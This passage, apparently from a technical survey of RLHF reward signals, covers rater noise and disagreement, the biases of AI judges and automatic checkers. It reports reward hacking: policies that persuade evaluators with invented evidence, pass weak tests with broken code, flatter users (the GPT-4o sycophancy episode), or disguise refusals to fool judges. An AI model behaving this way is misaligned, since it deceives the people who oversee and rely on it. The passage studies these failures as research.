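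*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) shows how old such comparisons can be. Its final reward models were trained on about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. More than half involved only human-written summaries and outputs from the first two supervised models. Less than a quarter involved any policy trained with RL, and those policies had been trained with earlier reward models. The final policy started from a supervised model that appeared in fewer than 3,000 of the comparisons, and none of the comparisons included outputs from the policy's subsequent RL training.

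More frequent labelling shortens the lag. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers newly trained models about once a week for five weeks. This yielded 22,000 of their 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. They also found that a reward model is less accurate when both responses in a pair score highly. Good responses may be harder to tell apart, and the training data contained few of them.

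In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human preference data with synthetic data of equal cost. For each synthetic comparison, one model writes the conversation and another picks the better response. The researchers priced these at one to two cents each and human comparisons at $1.30, so the same budget buys far more synthetic ones. They then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

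Most of the gains from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, then levelled off. With 10,000 human comparisons, which cost $13,000, two of the three models overtook the best result from synthetic data on helpfulness, but none did on summaries. Training on a small amount of human data could make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B's summaries beat the reference text 41% of the time before training, 20% after 230 human comparisons and 53% after 12,000.

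An AI judge produced these win rates, and it may share the biases of the models that made the synthetic data. The two kinds of data also contain different texts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of a human label. On a larger scale, *Skywork-Reward-V2* offers some evidence that human effort is worth paying for. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs hardly improved the reward model, and the researchers attribute most of the model's gains to human effort, which went into only a couple of percent of the final data.

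### Asking the same person twice

People often answer questions they have no opinion on. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

People who rate language models also produce non-attitudes. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated, and found that the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. Among the inconsistently rated pairs, 44 had exactly the same text, and they classed 57% of these as non-attitudes. That percentage doesn't apply to ratings in general,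 because the 44 pairs were all inconsistent.

A 100-point scale is also a harsher test of consistency than a comparison, because someone may give a story 60 one day and 80 the next while always preferring it to another story. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few cases.

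An unstable choice can still carry information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. They object to treating this weak preference as a firm one or as a random click.

Some instability may just be carelessness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless label as a coin flip. If a rater reads a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully, the chance that they choose the first output is

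$$\eta\, p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a careful rater would choose it. With $\eta = 0.8$ and $p = 0.9$, the result is 0.82. Carelessness pulls every preference towards an even split but never reverses one, so it has the effect of random error.

Ghafouri and colleagues think inconsistency is more than random noise, because the inconsistent raters in their data lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful various requests to a model were, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. However, the scale may explain part of this. A person who rates every dangerous request at 100 is perfectly consistent, while one who clicks at random averages about 50. On clearly harmful prompts, inconsistent raters would therefore give lower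 scores even if nobody had a lenient bias.

It is also uncertain whether removing such raters would produce a better reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave the question open. Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding workers who often disagreed with others didn't help, and that including low-confidence labels was better than omitting them.

### Asking the wrong question

A rater with a firm view may still give a score that doesn't reflect it. One person in PluriHarms gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The raters presumably cared about the danger, but the wording also affected their scores.

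Raters can also interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. Ghafouri and colleagues note that asking them again wouldn't reveal the problem, because each rater can apply their own meaning consistently.

Narrower questions reduce this confusion. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 62% of the time when they gave one overall preference between two responses, but 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged those qualities separately. Someone must still decide how much helpfulness to give up for a gain in safety, but with separate labels the developers decide this during training instead of each rater deciding it privately.

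Raw agreement rates can mislead because two people can often agree by chance. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), raters judged how AI agents handled private information. They agreed 78% of the time on which response was better and 76% of the time on whether a response left something out. But they marked an omission in only 16.5% of responses, and two people marking omissions at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.61 for the preferences and 0.12 for the omissions. When raters choose between two responses, chance agreement is usually about 50%, so the raw rates are easier to interpret.

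### What disagreement does to the number of labels

In early work on RLHF, raters agreed on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. The rate was 73% among the contractors who trained InstructGPT and 77% among a separate group that produced no training data. Bai, Jones and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

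Recent agreement rates vary more widely, mainly because the tasks are more varied. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three people compared responses in emotional conversations, and their average agreement was 58%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task and agreed on 80% for helpfulness but only 60% for summaries.

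How often people agree on which text is better depends as much on the difficulty of the pair as on the task. When the researchers in Stiennon et al. compared a supervised model's summary with a human-written one, they agreed about 80% of the time. When both summaries came from the same RL policy, they agreed about 65% of the time. GRPO always compares rollouts from the same policy, so training depends on the kind of comparison that people find harder.

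To see what disagreement costs, assume that every pair has a right answer and that each rater independently finds it with probability $q$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 2a - 1 = (2q-1)^2$$

If raters agree $a$ = 73% of the time, each is right $q$ = 84% of the time. If a vote for the better output counts as +1 and a vote for the worse one as −1, perfect raters average 1, but these raters average only $2q - 1$, or 0.68. (This is also Youden's $J$ for a verifier with equal false-positive and false-negative rates.) The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so making up for the weaker signal takes roughly $1/(2q-1)^2 = 1/(2a-1)$ times as many labels.

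| Agreement between two raters | Each rater is right | Labels needed, compared with perfect raters |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 1.7 times |
| 73% | 84% | 2.2 times |
| 65% | 77% | 3.3 times |
| 60% | 72% | 5 times |
| 56% | 67% | 8.3 times |

So the bill more than doubles when agreement falls from 73% to 60%, even if the price of a label stays the same.

Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other, and with the researchers, 72% of the time, which implies that each person was right about 83% of the time. At that accuracy, a majority of three labellers should be right 92% of the time and agree with a researcher 78% of the time. The observed agreement between the majority and a researcher was 77%. The researchers still usually collected one label per comparison because they preferred to cover more pairs.

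### When neither rater is wrong

The same numbers would appear if nobody had made a mistake, so they can't be used to separate errors from minority tastes. Suppose that in every pair 83% of people sincerely prefer one summary and 17% the other. Two people would then agree 72% of the time, and a vote of three would raise agreement just as before.

If 60% of readers prefer a plain style in lighthouse stories, 40% prefer a lyrical one, and everyone always chooses accordingly, two readers agree only 52% of the time. By the formula, 25 times as many labels are then needed. The extra labels would measure the 60–40 split more precisely, but they would not make either style better. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the split into a score gap of 0.4 in favour of the plain style, and training then pushes the policy towards plain stories for everyone. With a 50–50 split, the reward model would score both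 styles equally, even though every reader has a strong preference.

Asking the same person twice helps to separate taste from noise, because readers with settled tastes repeat their own choices even when they disagree with each other, while careless readers don't reliably repeat theirs. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking raters against themselves partly for this reason, and because there is no true label to check them against. In the three-day retest, people agreed with themselves about as often as different people agree with each other in many datasets. The retest had only ten people comparing one kind of answer, so it can't establish that this holds generally. If it did, settled taste would explain less of the disagreement than it seems to, and personalised reward models would be limited because they need each user to have a preference stable enough to learn.

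Raters can also find several responses acceptable, which a forced choice conceals. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The answer may be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it formed Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. In the study, 20 Malaysians accepted or rejected responses to 107 prompts on locally relevant topics, with three responses and three raters per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses won a majority, so picking a single winner would have discarded at least one response that most raters accepted.

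The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it may seem. The participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of the prompts would have passed the same test. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some give coherent local or practical grounds for a losing response. A reward model also doesn't have to pick one winner, since it can give two good responses similar scores. But a forced choice loses information, because a rater who likes both responses and a rater who likes neither may make the same choice.

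### Rewarding what raters can see

Lambert's textbook describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias". The noise is easy to document, but the bias depends on what raters notice. Bai, Jones and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this kind of error, because the reward model only learns the raters' preference for links more precisely.

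Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes such errors more common. They needed tasks with known answers, so they used two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and programming problems with unit tests. For the questions, a Llama-2-7B model picked an answer and argued for it. It was rewarded by either a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments or a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming problems, the researchers had found that people wrote only a few simple tests, so they imitated human checking by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest unit tests.

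People then judged outputs from before and after RL without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The following figures are the share of judgments that were wrong.

| Task and reward | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% |
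| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved 41% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained with the task-specific reward model and 65% afterwards, which is worse than chance. The trained model supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. On programming tasks, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed on other inputs.

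These models were small by today's standards, and the judges worked under time limits, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The programming model was also trained with a simulated rater, although real people did the final judging. But the direction of the effect is what one would expect when raters make errors that a policy can exploit. A policy can raise its reward by being right or by seeming right, and in these experiments it mostly learned to seem right. The researchers could detect this only because they had answer keys. For the questions, three to five people had chosen the correct answer without a time limit, which takes far more reading than a developer can do for every comparison.

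An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

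OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks avoid two problems with paid comparisons, since users give them for free and react to the model they are actually using. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI reports no training run without the clicks, so how much they contributed remains the company's judgment.

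The checks before release failed partly because they relied on similar reactions. OpenAI had shown the update to a small group of users, whose clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage suggested that they liked it. Its other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who had spent much longer with the model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

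## How the biases of AI judges reach the trained model

An AI judge can score every rollout, whereas human raters are too slow and expensive for that. The best evidence that an AI judge can replace them is still the experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which people rated the RLAIF and RLHF policies about equally on summaries and helpful dialogue. But the experiment covers only finished policies on a few tasks, so we can't learn from it why the judge was good enough or when it would no longer be.

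The case for using AI judges more widely depends on three assumptions. Judging a text must be easier than writing it, or a model couldn't supervise another that writes equally well. The judge's errors must be mostly random, so that they average out over many rollouts. The judge must also keep distinguishing better outputs from worse ones as the policy improves. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on all three assumptions, and the evidence is least favorable to the last two.

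### Whether judging is easier than writing

Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, which researchers call verification asymmetry. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the prime factors of a large number, which is hard, although checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. The paper also notes that developers tend to choose judges from the models that are best at solving the task, which would be unnecessary if judging were an easier and separate skill.

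Judging a piece of writing is sometimes easier than producing it, but not always. A reader who couldn't write a good lighthouse story can still notice that the keeper's name changes halfway through. But rejecting "I only eat at train stations" as a translation of the German idiom requires knowing the idiom, which is most of what translating it requires. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) notes that false claims are easy to catch when they break a rule of syntax or arithmetic, or contradict a cited source. A story can be dull without containing any of these errors.

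Zhou and colleagues had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and judge solutions to them. The judges had no answer key and wrote out their reasoning before accepting or rejecting a solution. Models that solved more problems were generally better judges. Judging ability rose linearly with solving ability on problems of medium difficulty, but depended little on it on the easiest problems. Judges also recognised correct solutions less often as problems got harder. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct responses in the easiest quarter of problems and 49% in the hardest quarter.

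Judging may well be easier than writing, but a model that can't do a task is usually a worse judge of it. The problems tested all had right answers, and for stories nobody has an equally clean measure of how well a model writes or judges them.

### Errors that depend on more than quality

Researchers test whether a judge's errors are random by changing one thing about a text or its presentation while holding the quality fixed. If the errors were random, the average score would stay the same.

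Position bias is a preference for whichever text the judge reads first, or last. It is the easiest bias to separate from quality, because the judge can compare the same two texts in both orders. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 models and answers to 100 prompts in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They were studying self-preference, but their data allow a rough estimate of position bias. For pairs of answers by models other than the judge, they designated one answer and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. If each answer was equally likely to be the designated one, doubling this rate gives the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same answer both times. That share is about 87% for Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat and 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 21% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1% for the small Llama-3.2-3B. The answers in each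 pair were nearly equal in quality, which is when order matters most, and unusable replies from the judge would also lower the share.

Length bias is a preference for longer texts even when the extra words add nothing. Quality is harder to hold fixed when testing for this bias, since a longer answer may be better because it covers more. One approach is to correct for length statistically. Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's responses with those of a baseline system, has a "style control" that adjusts the results for features such as length and formatting. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy that won over 95% of comparisons on the creative-writing prompts without this correction and 90.8% with it. By this estimate, length and formatting together accounted for at least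 four points. That policy wrote very unusual responses, as we'll see, so the gap may be different for ordinary stories.

Style bias is a preference for certain wording or formatting. To measure it, researchers rephrase a text without changing its content and score it again. Gupta and Joshi describe such an experiment with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. A policy trained against this model earned steadily more reward, but 43% of the gain disappeared when the researchers rephrased its responses. If the rephrasing preserved the logic, that share of the gain came from the wording.

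Information around the text also affects scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight judges scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note saying that the text was a revision and had previously received a certain score. The researchers picked that earlier score at random from the range below 4. The note lowered the average rating for seven of the eight judges, by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Averaged over all eight, the drop was 0.28 for creative writing and 0.05 for code review. Two simple fixes, asking the judge to reason first and warning it to disregard the note, didn't reduce the effect in the case where the researchers tried them.

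### Whether judges prefer their own writing

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own texts higher than they deserve. It is hard to identify, since a strong model may pick its own answers out of bias or because they are better.

Yang and colleagues tried to measure how much judges favour their own answers when quality is equal. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took no other part in the study, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equally good. The researchers measured how often each judge chose its own answer over an equally good one, showing each pair in both orders. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge chose the designated answer when other models had written both. The difference ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, which chose its own answers 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%,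 to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no clear bias.

These figures depend on the two scoring models. On deliberately difficult cases, three human experts agreed with the automatic sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time, so some judges may have correctly detected differences that the scoring models missed. The subtraction also only partly removes general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it removes them. A judge that favours long answers and also writes them will choose its own more often than the baseline predicts, without recognising them as its own.

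In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) let answer quality vary and measured it separately, by having three other models vote on which of two answers was better. They defined a judge's bias as the rate at which it chose its own answers minus the rate at which the vote chose them. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the vote agreed with them 74% of the time. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers 52.3% of the time and the vote chose them 54.5% of the time. Its measured bias was therefore −2.2 percentage points, although the 52.3% alone would suggest a slight bias toward itself.

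Smaller models showed a much larger gap, but this may reflect difficulty judging quality more than a preference for their own answers. The gap was 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. The researchers compared both with the same 70-billion-parameter opponent, and the smallest model presumably wrote few of the better answers. A judge choosing at random would have awarded itself half of the wins, and so would have shown nearly the same gap. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Roytburg and colleagues that similarly attributes about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about quality.

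Chae and colleagues had ten models select story constraints, such as an event or a character, instead of writing. Each model chose 20 constraints from a fixed list of 200, 30 times. All ten then rated the 300 selections on a scale from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Judges rated their own selections 0.18 points higher than those of other models, after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. Without two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the difference was 0.003.

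Judges gave selections labelled as their own an average score of about 4.9, compared with about 4.5 for selections labelled as another model's. Whether the label was true made almost no difference. This experiment can't rule out that judges favour their own prose, because it didn't include any prose they had written.

Style is the most likely source of any preference that remains. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the measured bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of the 70-billion-parameter version fell from 3.3 to 1.4. The rewriting may also have narrowed real differences in quality, which would reduce the measured bias of an uncertain judge too.

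Preference leakage is the same problem between related models. A judge may favour texts by a model from its own family or by one that learned from its outputs. Chen and colleagues avoided this by choosing voting models of different types from the judges they tested. Developers, however, often use related models. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the labelling model was a larger model related to the policy, and DeepSeek used its own DeepSeek-V3 to label preferences for R1. Leakage can't have inflated Lee and colleagues' main result, because people did the final judging, but it could inflate any result judged by a related model.

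### Nine judges and about two votes

A panel of models from different companies cancels out each member's biases only to the extent that the members make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far they do. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had answered the same question, and their majority answer counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how strongly the judges' errors correlated and converted the average correlation $\bar\phi$ into an effective number of independent judges:

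$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

With $k = 9$ judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, because its value can never exceed $1/\bar\phi$, which is about 2.6 here. If the nine judges had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

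These results come from sentence pairs rather than stories, and some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli found almost the same effective number of independent judges, 2.0, on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open models were worth somewhat more, 3.51 independent judges overall and 3.36 on the UltraFeedback preference data. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. Switching to a different model family therefore helps a little, but unrelated models still share many errors.

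### Which biases the policy can learn

A judge's bias can affect a policy trained with GRPO only if it varies between rollouts of the same prompt, as a preference for a particular turn of phrase can. Chen and colleagues write the judge's score as the true quality of a text plus a bias, $s(y) = q(y) + b(y)$. GRPO only compares a prompt's rollouts with each other, so a bias that adds the same amount to all of them cancels out. For example, if a judge gives an extra half point to anything its own model family wrote, and the policy belongs to that family, every rollout gets the half point and training is unaffected. The same bonus would distort a leaderboard, or a set of preference pairs that mixes texts from several families.

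If the order of the responses is random, position bias adds noise that weakens the training signal, but the policy can't learn to exploit it because it can't control where its text appears. It can control length and style, so it can learn to exploit biases toward those. Suppose one story deserves a point more than another, but the weaker story is 300 words longer and the judge adds half a point per 100 extra words. The weaker story then wins by half a point, and training makes long stories more likely.

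Policies take much longer to exploit some of a judge's biases than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task. A short training run can therefore show no problems even if the judge has biases that would ruin a longer run.

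### A judge facing a better writer

An AI judge may miss more of a policy's mistakes as the policy improves. Zhou and colleagues found that judges easily caught the mistakes of weak models but missed many of those made by strong ones. The judges accepted correct solutions only slightly more often when a stronger model wrote them. Harder problems don't explain the missed mistakes, because the rate at which judges rejected incorrect solutions showed no consistent relationship with difficulty. Strong models seem to make mistakes that look more like correct work.

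Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without a reference answer rejected 68% of incorrect outputs from weak generators but only 17% of those from strong ones. If it accepted 90% of correct outputs from both groups, its Youden's $J$ would fall from 0.58 with weak generators to 0.07 with strong ones, and the average difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect output would shrink to about an eighth.

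*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* points to a limit from statistics that helps to explain why. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of good texts and $P_-$ that of bad ones, as described by the features that the judge can recognise. A judge that accepts the set of texts $A$ has

$$J = P_+(A) - P_-(A) \le \max_{B}\,\big[P_+(B) - P_-(B)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is 1 if good and bad texts never share the same features and 0 if the features are equally common in both. This limit falls when a policy's bad outputs come to resemble its good ones, and exceeding it requires a judge that recognises more features, not a different prompt or threshold.

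Zhou and colleagues compared different generators on problems with objective answers but didn't train a policy. Gupta and Joshi note that no one has yet measured the effect directly during reinforcement learning. A policy under training might do better than these figures suggest, because its weaknesses differ from another model's. It might also do worse, because training searches for whatever the judge overlooks.

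### Policies trained to satisfy a judge

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, ran such training in a setting where they could compare the judge with a stronger one. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses to a broad mix of prompts on a scale of 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scored examples to train smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

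Some of the smaller judges were non-reasoning judges, which learned to output a score immediately. The others were reasoning judges, which first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores. RL then rewarded them more the closer their scores came to the gold score. The researchers trained reasoning judges only up to 8 billion parameters because they need far more computation than non-reasoning ones.

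The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They used prompts that the judges hadn't seen, with eight rollouts per prompt. Like Lee and colleagues, they weighted each possible score by its probability. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 further prompts.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the highest possible score from their training judge, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. This is the overoptimisation described earlier. A larger training judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

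With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. But the Llama policy had learned to refuse the task and surround the refusal with text that misled the judge into approving it. The researchers inspected 100 of its outputs and found this consistently. The policy had never trained on the gold judge, so the rising scores would usually have been taken as confirmation that it had improved.

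The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the experiment. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time. The policy has only 8 billion parameters, but it scored slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's "hard prompts", but a second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses, reached 86.2% there and 90.8% on creative writing. Policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show that the deception would work as well on another company's judge.

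The usual test of a judge, its agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, did not reveal the problem in advance. The table shows this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 when agreement is perfect.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
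| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Showed similar hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by RL only | 86.0 | Showed similar hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 14B judge that was given criteria agreed most with the gold judge, but policies still hacked it. The 4B judge that had copied the gold judge's reasoning had nearly the lowest agreement, yet the policies trained with it scored highly. Agreement was measured on a fixed set of ordinary responses from various models, so it couldn't show how a judge would score the strange responses that the policies later discovered.

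Even the rising gold scores didn't mean better writing. The small judge may have picked up the gold judge's weaknesses by learning to imitate its reasoning, though the experiment doesn't test this. A policy that found a weakness in the small judge would then also have found one in the gold judge. If so, training a judge to resemble the final evaluator makes the final evaluation less informative.

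### What the remedies repair

Swapping the order of two texts and averaging the results takes little compute and removes the average effect of position, but it can't recover a preference the judge never had. If a judge gives a 90% probability to whichever translation comes first, both average 50%, which removes the misleading preference but gives no signal about which translation is better. For a judge like Llama-3.2-3B in Yang and colleagues' data, that would happen with almost every close pair.

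Length control deals with a bias the policy can exploit, but it needs an assumption about how much length is worth. A fixed penalty per word would also penalize a story for including a scene it needs. In Liu and colleagues' results, Arena-Hard's style correction lowered the deceptive policy's score by only a few points, because the judge's error had little to do with length. The gold judge also failed to detect the deception after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions several times to warn about it.

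Breaking the judgment into parts can weaken self-preference. Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers on five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and decide by majority. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among the models that had shown it most strongly. Some bias remained, however, and criteria alone didn't stop the hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Mixed panels have given conflicting results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, trained a small network to adjust the results of each judge's comparisons so that the judge's ranking of models moved towards the panel's consensus. On 100 new open-ended prompts, the judges' average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81, mostly because the worst judges improved. Kohli, by contrast, found that established ways of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an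 independent one, even with the correct answers available. The two results are compatible if panels mainly correct judges that differ from the rest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by most judges survives in the consensus, where a policy trained against the panel could still exploit it. Gupta and Joshi note that the aggregation methods they reviewed hadn't been tried inside RL, where a panel of nine would also multiply the computation needed to score every rollout.

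The remaining option is to calibrate the judge on a few human labels. Suppose it scores $N$ stories and people score a random sample of $n$ of them. The average human score $\mu$ for all the stories can then be estimated as

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - s_j)$$

where $s$ is the judge's score and $h$ the human one. If the judge's average is 7.4 and people score the sample 0.9 points lower than the judge did, the corrected average is 6.5. This makes evaluation fairer, but the savings are limited. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

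Subtracting 0.9 from every score has no effect on GRPO training. The correction has to depend on the text, for instance on its length, using the human labels to estimate how much the judge overrates a story for each extra 100 words. This works only for biases somebody has thought to include, and only while the labelled stories resemble what the policy now writes.

Human labels are more useful for detecting when training has gone wrong. People discovered the deception that two strong judges had rewarded just by reading the outputs. At about a dollar per judgment, having people rate 100 fresh rollouts every 100 steps of a 1,200-step run would cost around $1,200.

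## What an automatic checker can and cannot score

Length, tone or a cleverly worded refusal can raise the score an AI judge gives, but none of them makes an answer of 407 match a correct answer of 408. This makes program-based checks attractive for training, and they also take very little compute. But they only work where a program can test for success, and even there they make mistakes.

### What makes a task verifiable

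A task is verifiable if a procedure fixed before training can decide whether an output succeeds, using only the output and, if needed, a key prepared in advance. A competition problem usually needs a key, but a sudoku doesn't, because the puzzle's rules determine whether a filled grid is right. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* similarly distinguishes problems that come with their own test cases from problems that only someone with privileged information, such as the official answers, can check.

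An AI judge with fixed weights and a fixed prompt is a fixed procedure, just as an automatic checker is. But when it scores a story about a lighthouse, there is no agreed standard of success to check its verdict against. Verifiability therefore depends on the criterion as well as the task. For example, we can verify that a poem has fourteen lines but not that it is good.

Checkers work in four main ways, and a pass means something different in each. An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key, so an answer can pass even if the working is wrong. A test runs a program on chosen inputs, and a pass covers only those inputs. A formal check establishes a precisely stated property, for example that a poem has fourteen lines, or that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. (The proof must be written in a language such as Lean, which was designed for machine-checkable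 mathematics.) The result is as reliable as the checking program, but it covers only that property. A reference comparison checks a free-text answer against a reference text. Because the same answer can be worded in many ways, this usually requires a language model, which can misjudge meaning as an AI judge can, although its question is much narrower.

### Wei's law and its weak points

In his 2025 post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict correlates closely with quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality.

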